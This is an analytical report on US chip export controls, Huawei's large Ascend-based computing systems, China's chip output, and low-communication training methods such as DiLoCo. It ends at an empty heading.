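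The H20 also has faster links than the H800, because BIS had dropped the interconnect threshold and Nvidia could give the chip the full 900 GB/s of the H100. Relative to its processing power, the H20 can exchange almost seven times as much data as an H100, which makes it easier to keep a large number of H20s busy. In this respect, the revised rule made the remaining chips easier to combine, although BIS had meant it to stop buyers from combining weaker chips.

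In early 2025 Chinese companies reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. The Institute for Progress called this more than six times the size of Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis that was then the largest AI cluster, with 200,000 chips. That ratio is based on the number of chips, and it would be quite different by other measures because Colossus used H100s.

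| Measure | H20 order compared with 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6.7 times |
| Total TPP | About the same |
| Speed at inference, if each H20 is 20 percent faster | About 8 times |

The right measure depends on the purpose. TPP matters most for training a large model, and inference performance matters most for answering millions of questions. Training and inference also overlap more than they used to, because developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the best of them. Producing those answers is inference, so a chip that is poor at conventional training can still contribute a lot to a new model.

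*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes a 2024 BIS rule on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use. The rule measures memory by its data rate per unit of area and doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could therefore import an H20 with the memory stacks attached, even though it could not freely import the stacks on their own. The Institute for Progress proposed either restricting any data-centre chip packaged with controlled memory or adding a threshold for memory speed.

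The H20 passed every test that BIS applied to single chips, but in April 2025 the government required a licence to export it, without changing the chip thresholds. It used a separate part of the 2022 rule, which covered exports for use in large supercomputers in China. The Institute for Progress estimated that about 2,700 H20s in one cluster would be enough to exceed that part's limit. Buyers would have needed to split their chips among roughly 500 separate clusters to stay within it.

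### The B30A

A dispute also arose that year over a chip that would have been weak only compared with the best ones. In August 2025 President Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a reduced version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips, and spoke of taking "30% to 50% off of it". Press reports described a chip called the B30A. Nvidia's B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of memory. The B30A would have one die and four stacks, with half the B300's performance at about half the price.

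The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argues that such a reduction would achieve little, because a buyer that wants the performance of 10,000 B300s could order 20,000 B30As. The institute holds that the performance of whole clusters matters more than that of single chips, so chips should be compared by performance per dollar. On that measure, the B30A would be about as good as the B300. Tim Fist, a co-author of the analysis, called the B30A the best Nvidia chip in different packaging, according to a news report by Karen Freifeld. Nvidia declined to comment to her.

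The institute estimated what it would cost to build a cluster of B30As with the same processing power and memory speed as a cluster of B300s. It took the typical costs of a large training cluster as 71 percent for servers, 19 percent for the network between them and 10 percent for energy. The buyer would need twice as many B30A servers. Each would cost about 55 percent as much, so the bill for servers would rise by a tenth. The network would cost twice as much, because there would be twice as many chips to connect. Energy would cost 0.8 times as much. Altogether:

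0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

The B30A cluster would therefore cost about a quarter more, which the institute's summary rounds down to 20 percent. The institute thought state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

These are rough figures for a chip that Nvidia had not announced. The energy estimate is probably too low, because the institute took it from the H20. An H20 saves power by doing less arithmetic, whereas a B30A would be half of a B300 working at full speed. If energy cost the same as for a B300 cluster, the ratio would rise only to 1.26. If the network cost three times as much instead of twice, and the energy estimate stayed the same, the ratio would be 1.43. The conclusion that a buyer could afford to make up for the weaker chip holds in both cases.

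The government would have had to make an exception to the chip thresholds for the B30A. Its estimated TPP of 30,000 was almost twice that of an H100 and nearly 19 times the 1,600 threshold, and its density would have been about the same as the B300's. The dispute was about whether cutting each chip's performance by a percentage was a sensible condition for the exception. The institute's case is hard to rebut, because a buyer could offset a 30 percent cut by buying 1.43 times as many chips, and a 50 percent cut by buying twice as many.

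Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell the B30A in China. As the institute presents the case for allowing this, sales would meet Chinese demand that Huawei and other local companies would otherwise fill. With less revenue, those companies would develop more slowly and compete less with US firms abroad. Supporters of this view can accept that the B30A would strengthen Chinese AI now, because they expect its sale to hold back Chinese chipmaking later.

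The institute replied that Chinese companies could not make enough chips to fill the gap, because export controls had cut them off from the best manufacturing equipment. It added that China would protect its own chipmakers whatever the United States sold. Chinese regulators had recently barred companies from buying the H20, even though the US government had begun to approve limited sales.

The reply about manufacturing is convincing for the next year or two. After that, it depends on the equipment controls, which the institute wanted to tighten. If those controls hold, Huawei will remain short of chips, and selling B30As would bring the United States little strategic benefit. If they fail, lost revenue might hurt Huawei more, but only if the Chinese government lets foreign chips take Huawei's customers.

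According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), the Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to allow sales of the B30A to China. Soon afterwards it agreed to allow sales of the older H200, and a January 2026 rule set conditions on those sales, including limits on quantity. The H200 uses the same processor die as the H100, with more and faster memory, and has about half the processing power expected of the B30A.

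### What weaker chips cost the buyer

Critics of chip controls point out that software can partly make up for weaker chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), whose subtitle calls hardware-centric controls futile, urges the US government to study the papers and code that Chinese laboratories publish, partly to learn how they get the most out of chips the controls don't cover. DeepSeek's work on the H800 is a good example.

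But making up for weak chips costs money, and how much depends on how the manufacturer weakened them. The institute's price and power figures allow a comparison between the H20 and the B30A.

| Goal | Weaker chips needed | Cost of servers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the processing power of one server with eight H200s | 53 H20s, in 6.7 servers | $1 million instead of $400,000 to $500,000 | 28 kilowatts instead of 10 |
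| Match the processing power of one server with eight B300s | 16 B30As, in two servers | $586,000 instead of $530,000 | About 0.8 times as much, on the institute's estimate |

A company that trains models on H20s pays at least twice as much for servers and almost three times as much for power, and it has to connect nearly seven times as many chips. Having more parts also means more breakdowns. These are serious disadvantages in a competition where the largest projects already cost billions of dollars, and the B30A would have imposed very few of them.

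A limit on individual chips therefore makes computing power more expensive, by an amount that depends on what the limit measures. The 2023 rule greatly raised the cost of training because it forced Nvidia to sell a large, expensive chip with little processing power. It barely raised the cost of inference because it did not measure memory. The 2022 rule raised the cost of both only slightly, because the H800's slower links had little effect on developers who planned around them.

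Price is a less suitable basis for a legal threshold because the seller sets it and could change it to comply, even though performance per dollar matters more to a buyer than performance per chip. Performance density may be the best available substitute, since a chip that does little arithmetic for its area is usually expensive to make relative to its performance.

Scarcity can raise the cost of making up for weak chips with large numbers, which is possible only if someone can supply them. Nvidia was short of manufacturing capacity in 2025, and an H20 uses many of the same scarce inputs as a far more powerful chip. Supplying seven H20s in place of one H100 uses much more of the world's silicon and memory. This limits how many H20s buyers can get, but it also leaves fewer powerful chips for customers in the United States, which is one reason the institute opposed the sales.

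A tax deters only buyers who cannot pay it. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by the institute, said that money had "never been the problem" for his company, but bans on advanced chips were. His statement supports the controls to the extent that they kept chips out of China altogether, but it also suggests that DeepSeek would gladly have paid a quarter more for a cluster of B30As.

For a buyer like that, the number of chips it can get matters at least as much as the speed of each. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that leading AI models require both high-quality chips and very large volumes of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argued that what mattered most about H200 sales to China was whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand chips of that class or several million.

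## Huawei's computing systems built from many weaker chips

The Chinese electronics company Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. On paper, its CloudMatrix 384 has about 1.7 times the processing power of the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's leading system when CloudMatrix appeared in 2025, although each Huawei chip has less than a third of the power of each Nvidia chip. US thresholds for single chips do not stop Huawei from selling its own designs in China. The cost of making so many chips work together and the number of chips China can produce do limit it.

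### How Huawei joins 384 chips

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Huawei, describe the system in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The system's AI chip, the Ascend 910C, is a package of two processor dies and eight stacks of memory. Each server holds eight of these chips, four general-purpose processors and seven switches, which are chips that route data. The 48 servers fill 12 cabinets.

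Four more cabinets hold only a second layer of 112 switches, divided into seven groups of 16. Each switch in a server connects to all 16 switches in one group, so data can travel between any two AI chips. Across both layers, the system has 448 switches for its 384 AI chips.

The second layer can carry as much traffic as all the servers can send, so data does not have to queue there. Zuo and colleagues report that data transfer between two chips is less than 3 percent slower when they are in different servers than when they share one, and that the added delay is under a millionth of a second. For up to 384 chips, a CloudMatrix therefore avoids the slow links between servers that DeepSeek had to work around. A separate network connects one CloudMatrix to another.

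### Peak figures and measured ones

Most published comparisons with Nvidia use peak figures, which come from the design and assume that every chip is always busy. The best known is SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which compares the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gives the totals for 16-bit arithmetic as 300 petaflops for Huawei's system and 180 for Nvidia's (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). The last column below divides each ratio by the number of chips.

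| Peak or design figure | CloudMatrix 384 compared with GB200 NVL72 | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 times | |
| 16-bit processing | 1.7 times | 0.31 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times | 0.68 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times | 0.39 |
| Power | 4.1 times | 0.77 |

Each Ascend 910C has a total processing performance (TPP), the US measure, of about 12,500. That is four-fifths of an H100's, compared with about 40,000 for each chip in the Nvidia rack.

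The measured figures are for inference with DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, each Ascend chip produced 1,943 tokens a second with the wait between tokens kept under 50 milliseconds. When they cut the permitted wait to 15 milliseconds, the rate fell to 538. For comparison, they quote 1,850 tokens a second for each H800 in DeepSeek's own service. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei, because its figure comes from a controlled test while DeepSeek's is an average over live traffic.

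Zuo and colleagues put more weight on tokens per unit of peak processing power, where their system beats published results for both the H800 and the H100. This measure favours chips with a low peak, because the speed of generating an answer depends mostly on memory speed. The tests do support the claim that an Ascend chip can roughly keep up with an H800 at running a large model. They didn't include the GB200, so the lead of 1.7 times over Nvidia's rack is still based only on peak figures.

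### What the extra chips cost

The first drawback is the amount of hardware needed to link the chips. Because a CloudMatrix spreads over 16 cabinets, Huawei had to connect it with optical fibre, which needs a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 transceivers, or 18 for every AI chip. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 H100s and two layers of switches, but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the optical parts made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

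The second is time, because when more chips share a job, each has less arithmetic to do before it needs results from the others, but the exchanges don't shrink in proportion. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measures this on a CloudMatrix training a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Before the institute's engineers improved the software, data exchange took up 52.2 percent of the chips' recorded working time. Nearly half of that time was spent combining partial results from chips that split a layer between them or worked on different data, and more than a third was spent passing results from one group of layers to the next. Sending text to the right experts, which had taken DeepSeek so much effort on the H800, accounted for only 14.5 percent because Huawei's links are fast.

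Failures also become more frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. The chance that at least one chip breaks down that day is 0.7 percent with 72 chips, 4 percent with 384 and 56 percent with 8,192. Thousands of transceivers add more parts that can fail. One fault can stop a large training run, and the operator then has to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

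A CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times the power of the Nvidia rack for 1.7 times the peak processing, so each operation takes about 2.5 times as much energy. Patel and colleagues think this matters little in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. They describe China as short of silicon and the West as short of power. If so, Huawei's design uses more of a resource that China has plenty of, though customers still have to pay for the extra electricity.

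Software is a further difficulty, caused more by switching supplier than by the number of chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a paper on an image model, reports having to rebuild several components because the versions written for Nvidia chips did not exist on Ascend or behaved differently. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running models on Ascend, found that Huawei's version of a popular program for serving models had only some of the Nvidia version's features, and that these varied by release.

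### Utilisation

Several of these costs show up in a single number, utilisation, which is the share of peak performance that a system actually achieves. For training, engineers usually calculate it as

utilisation = (6 × parameters in use × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak rate per chip)

The top line is the useful arithmetic done each second, by the rule of thumb already applied to DeepSeek-V3. It leaves out calculations that chips repeat to save memory. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of chips a job needs:

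number of chips = useful operations needed per second / (peak rate per chip × utilisation)

Halving the utilisation therefore doubles the number of chips. Huawei's own training of a model with 718 billion parameters, described in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), shows what this means in practice. The company began with about 4,000 Ascend chips at 18.9 percent utilisation, which processed 610,000 tokens a second. After its engineers had reorganised the work, about 6,000 chips ran at 30.0 percent and processed 1.46 million. At the old utilisation, that speed would have taken

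6,000 × 30.0 / 18.9 ≈ 9,500 chips

so better software saved Huawei about 3,500 chips. The Shenzhen engineers gained even more, nearly tripling the utilisation of their CloudMatrix.

Utilisation can also be low on Nvidia chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for training on the B300, and restarts lowered the average to 18 percent.

| Training run | Chip | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
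| Pangu Ultra MoE, before and after | Ascend | 18.9 and 30.0 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Shenzhen, before and after | Ascend 910C | 11.7 and 34.2 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | About 33 percent |
| Beam | B300 | 21 percent |

These runs involved different models and tasks, so the table isn't a ranking of the chips. It does suggest that good engineers can get about as large a share of the peak out of Ascend chips as others get out of Nvidia's. But the Ascend 910C has a lower peak than the B300, so at 34.2 percent it does about 270 trillion useful operations a second, while a B300 at only 21 percent does about 470 trillion.

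The GB200 rack's 180 petaflops is 60 percent of the CloudMatrix's 300, so the CloudMatrix loses its lead if its utilisation falls to 60 percent of the rack's, for example 18 percent against 30. With the untuned software in Shenzhen, its utilisation might well have been below that level.

Developers can also design the model to suit the chip. Huawei simulated around 10,000 designs before choosing one for Pangu Ultra MoE. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, explains in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) that the 910C is strong at multiplying large arrays but relatively weak at other arithmetic and at reading memory. The company therefore gave its model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10 percent faster.

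### The Atlas systems

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, is much larger. The full design has 8,192 chips, covers about 1,000 square metres and peaks at 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) on 8-bit numbers, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*. It has 160 cabinets, 32 of which are only for communication (Techzine, *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*). The version Huawei presented in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full design (Jin, 2026, *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*).

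The growth comes entirely from using more chips. Eight exaflops spread over 8,192 chips is about 980 trillion operations a second for each Ascend 950. The efficiency figures of Zuo and colleagues imply about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the older 910C. The full Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips as a CloudMatrix but only about 14 times the 8-bit peak.

The Atlas 960, which Huawei announced in September 2026, uses faster chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* reports the same 8 exaflops from 4,096 chips, half as many as before. That is about 1,950 trillion operations per second per chip, so the Ascend 960 chip, due in 2027, would roughly match the 8-bit peak of the H100 from 2022.

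Huawei has also tried to reduce the power used by the links by moving the optical parts closer to the processors. It says that 5,500 of the new units replace 40,000 ordinary transceivers and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 130 watts for every AI chip. It claims that the system will be available 99.8 percent of the time, which still allows for more than 17 hours a year out of service. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* also reports a claim that the Atlas 960 will train very large models 2.3 times as fast as the Atlas 950. The two full designs have the same peak performance, so the gain would have to come from better utilisation, unless Huawei was comparing the new system with a smaller Atlas 950. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested these claims.

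Reports disagree about what Huawei has sold. NDTV Profit puts sales at more than 1,000 Atlas 950 systems, but TechNode gives that figure for systems based on the 910C and reports only that the 950 has entered commercial use. TechNode's version is more plausible, since 1,000 full Atlas 950s would need more than eight million chips, while 1,000 of the 910C-based CloudMatrix systems would need 384,000.

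### What Ascend chips have trained

Ascend chips can run finished models, which is easier than training them. Huawei adapted its systems to run DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* attributes much of the demand for Huawei's chips to V4.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the computation, a model learns general patterns from a vast amount of text. The developer then adapts the model to follow instructions or do particular tasks, which is called post-training. As of June 2026, none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026).

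Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE had completed every stage on Ascend chips a year earlier. Huawei rated it as comparable to DeepSeek-R1, so Shen's statement holds only if Pangu was no longer among the top models by mid-2026. That is likely, given how fast the field moves. In January 2026 the Beijing start-up Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei servers (ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다*).

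DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a much larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but the training in Shenzhen was only post-training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports this as a claim from the Shenzhen government and puts the cluster at 1,000 chips.

The most substantial case came in November 2026, when China Telecom reported that it had pre-trained a 285-billion-parameter model in its Xing 4 series on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, and that a trillion-parameter model was in training. It then released the weights of a 285-billion-parameter version (Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*).

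All these accounts come from the developers, from Huawei or from Chinese officials. Outsiders can use published weights to check how good a model is, but not to find out which chips trained it. Even so, the technical reports are believable, partly because they include unflattering details, such as a starting utilisation of 11.7 percent.

The scale is modest compared with the largest US projects. On paper, 8,192 Ascend 910Cs equal about 6,500 H100s, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in early 2025. Chinese developers have shown that they can pre-train a large model on thousands of weaker chips, but not yet on hundreds of thousands.

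### How many chips China can make

Using more chips can make up for each chip's weakness only if someone can make enough of them. The CloudMatrix was weak evidence that China could do so, because Patel and colleagues found that most of its processor dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei had got around US sanctions by buying through another firm. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the older 910B chips and 1.05 million 910C chips.

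Before the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, Huawei had also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. Most came from Samsung, which told Wccftech that it strictly follows US export rules. Patel and colleagues add that some memory still reached China attached to cheap processors, from which buyers could remove it.

Once those supplies run out, Huawei depends on Chinese factories. These factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, the only ones that can print the finest circuits in a single step. They use older machines and expose each layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Estimates of their 2025 output range from about 20,000 to 50,000 advanced silicon wafers a month, and differ partly because analysts disagree about what counts as advanced.

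Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and half of them were to be Ascend 950s, according to the Taiwanese news report *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (聯合新聞網), citing the Wall Street Journal. If the other half were all 910Cs, the year's output would have the peak processing power of about 960,000 H100s, or 380,000 of the chips in a GB200 rack. The real total is probably lower, because some of that half may be older models. Demand exceeded the planned shipments, and Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the Ascend 950 rose by about 20 percent.

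Optimists can point to Chinese manufacturers' aim of producing more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. Huawei plans to release a new generation of chips every year and to keep doubling computing capacity, according to *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that their only problem was too little production capacity. He expected the shortage to last through 2028 and to ease considerably within about five years.

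The pessimists start from the size of the gap. The research firm Bernstein put China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14 percent of the US level and expected it to remain far behind in 2030. If China's total grew in step with the planned wafers, from 30,000 to 500,000 a month, it would reach

0.14 × 500,000 / 30,000 ≈ 2.3

times the US level of 2025. China would then catch up by 2030 only if US computing power had grown no more than 2.3-fold in five years. If each wafer also yielded four times as much computing power, the figure would rise to about nine, but US companies are buying better chips every year too. Analysts cited in the Taiwanese report thought China would need at least ten years to build its own extreme ultraviolet machines, and perhaps fifty.

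Like the H20, the Ascend 910C makes the shortage worse because it delivers little computing performance for the scarce parts it uses. It contains as many processor dies and memory stacks as Nvidia's B300, but its peak rate on 16-bit numbers is about a third as high.

The pessimists have the better case up to 2030. They point to machines that China does not have, while the optimists rely on a plan to multiply output more than fifteen-fold without them. But the shortage limits the national total much more than it limits any single project. The 8,192 chips that China Telecom used are about half a percent of Huawei's expected output for 2026, and a cluster of 200,000 would take 13 percent. The government could have such a cluster built, but Alibaba, Tencent and the other companies already waiting for chips would have to wait longer.

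## Training one model across several sites

A developer that can't fit enough chips into one building can spread them over several, but the links between buildings are usually much slower than the links inside. With ordinary training methods, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. Since 2023 researchers have found ways for distant sites to train one model while exchanging hundreds or thousands of times less data. In direct comparisons on models of up to 10 billion parameters, these methods work about as well as ordinary training. They also work over the public internet, although the largest runs there have used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models.

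### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In data-parallel training, the standard way to use many chips, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. At every step, each group calculates a gradient, which is a list of how much each parameter should change. Before the next step, the groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical.

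A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each gradient exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. With one exchange per step, a run of about 235,000 steps would take roughly 5,000 years.

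### Exchanging updates less often

The best-known alternative is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. Each site starts a round with the same model, θ, and trains its own copy on its own data for a few dozen or a few hundred steps, without contacting the others. At the end of the round, *M* sites have *M* different copies, θ₁ to θ*M*. They calculate the average change:

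Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ*M*)] / *M*

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the plain average of the copies. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so the shared model keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This worked better than plain averaging. Every site then receives the new shared model and begins another round.

The copies drift apart during a round, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues tested how much this matters using eight groups of chips and a model of 150 million parameters, which they had first trained for 24,000 steps in the usual way. The groups then trained for 64,000 steps and exchanged updates every 500, so they communicated only 128 times. The final model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computation and data. Exchanging updates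 less often made the model only slightly worse, with perplexity 2.9 percent higher for an exchange every 1,000 steps than for one every 50.

For a larger example, take a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, estimate that each step would take 26 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, one full set of changes is 810 gigabytes. A link of 10 gigabits a second (Gbit/s) would carry it in

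405 billion × 16 bits / 10 billion bits per second = 648 seconds

or about 11 minutes. If the chips do nothing during the exchange, 3,000 steps of training look like this.

| Exchange every | Data each site sends | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2,430 terabytes | 4 percent |
| 100 steps | 24 terabytes | 80 percent |
| 300 steps | 8 terabytes | 92 percent |

Charles and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation for the same model. Ordinary training needed a link of 324 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. DiLoCo needed 34 Gbit/s with an exchange every 100 steps and 13 Gbit/s with one every 300. The required speed falls much less than the amount of data because the original DiLoCo sends nothing for most of a round and then sends the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, evens out the traffic by sending fragments of the model at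 different times while the chips keep working.

Developers can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 72 billion parameters trained over the internet with one exchange every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 changes, a site sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position. It keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round. Each block takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every change at 32 bits, which shrinks each exchange 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Compression and less frequent exchanges together cut the data sent by a factor of about 4,400 compared with a full exchange at every step.

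### Results of the main runs

The table lists the main published runs. INTELLECT-1's computation figure comes from Epoch AI, and the others are calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Exchanges and links | Computation, FLOP | Result against ordinary training |
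|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 groups of chips | Every 500 steps | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | Perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 |
| DiLoCo scaling study, 2025 | 10 billion (largest) | 1, 2 or 4 copies | Every 30 steps; simulated links | 1.2 × 10²² | Error 0.2 percent lower with two copies, 0.3 percent higher with four |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Every 100 steps; internet | 6 × 10²² | MMLU 32.7 percent against 41.7 for Llama 2 7B |
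| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | Approved participants | Compressed, every step; internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | MMLU 24.2 percent, no better than guessing |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Open to anyone with eight B200 chips | Every 30 steps; internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | MMLU 67.1 percent against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 8 groups in four US regions | One fragment per step; 2 to 5 Gbit/s | – | 64.1 against 64.4 percent on benchmarks, in separate tests |
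| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330, mostly with consumer chips | Model split between sites; internet | 2.6 × 10²² | 63 percent as efficient; slightly worse model |

Only some of these are fair tests of the method. In the two earlier Google studies, the researchers trained matching models both ways, but the internet runs mostly lack such a match. INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, scored below Meta's Llama 2 7B on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues report, but Llama was trained on different text with about 40 percent more computation. Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B with little more than half the computation, but Llama dates from 2023 and developers have since learned to select better text. Compared with K2, a conventionally trained model that took about 15 percent more computation, Covenant-72B scored higher on three tests and lower on four. That is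 a good result for a run over ordinary internet connections, but the comparison can't reveal a small loss from the training method.

Consilience, by Nous Research, used several times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven tests. Completing a large distributed run therefore does not guarantee a capable model, though the poor scores may have had causes other than the distance between the sites.

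Google DeepMind's latest method lets groups of chips keep training when another group is slow or breaks down. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program that collects fragments from each group and does not need all of them to respond. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained more than 20 times as fast as it would have with ordinary methods over the same links. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would arrange faster links in advance. A more useful finding is that eight scattered groups trained at about the same speed as eight groups in one data centre.

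The evidence on quality comes from separate models of up to 9 billion parameters. They matched ordinarily trained models on text and did slightly worse on images. After further training to follow instructions, a 5-billion-parameter version scored 18.6 percent on a test of knowledge, compared with 21.4 percent for the ordinarily trained model, but 35.4 percent on mathematics, compared with 23.8 percent. Differences this large in both directions look more like noise than a consistent loss of quality.

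### Companies with several campuses

Developers train a model across several sites for two different reasons, which people often confuse. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link several of their own data centres from communities that pool their computers over the internet. The cloud companies already have enough computing power for a leading model and want to use it across more than one site.

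The usual reason for splitting a training run across sites is electricity supply. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts is hard to supply in one place and easier to supply across several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run divided among a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first. Microsoft and Google are already building very large, interconnected data centres.

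These companies may not need DiLoCo. In simulation, ordinary training of a 405-billion-parameter model required 324 Gbit/s, which is far too much for a home connection, but a single modern optical fibre can carry many times that. A leading model would need a faster link, because a larger cluster finishes each step sooner, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres can afford fibre between them.

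For such a company, low-communication methods are attractive mainly because they tolerate breakdowns and make use of spare chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so one fails roughly every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that can drop the failed parts and continue does useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for training split into eight decoupled groups. The researchers also trained a small model on two generations of Google's chips at once. The slowest groups ran 18 percent behind the fastest, but the model lost no quality, so weaker chips at one site can add to the work of stronger ones at another.

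### Volunteers on the internet

Volunteer projects can connect their members but struggle to find enough of them. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had taken about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models of the day, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, had an effective rate of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 1/300 of a leading data centre's. Templar produced Covenant-72B in March 2026, using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3.

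According to Epoch AI, decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and leading runs about 5-fold. If both rates continued, the gap between them would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can keep this up. It uses two earlier projects to estimate how large such networks could become. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model like GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI would buy a site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to catch up this decade.

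The Bitcoin comparison seems too generous. Bitcoin automatically pays its miners for work that anyone can check instantly, and nobody has yet found an equally dependable way to make money from a jointly trained model. Recent growth also looks slower than 20-fold. Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect finished in late 2024, so growth was roughly 5-fold a year, no faster than at the leading companies. Two runs are little evidence, but at that pace the gap would stay the same.

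Producing the model's answers for reinforcement learning is easy to spread across sites, because the computers that do it can use a version of the model that is a few updates old and need to send back only text. Prime Intellect collected answers from more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and producing them took four times as much computation as the training itself. If developers put more of their computation into reinforcement learning, as many have, slow links between sites will matter less.

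### What remains costly

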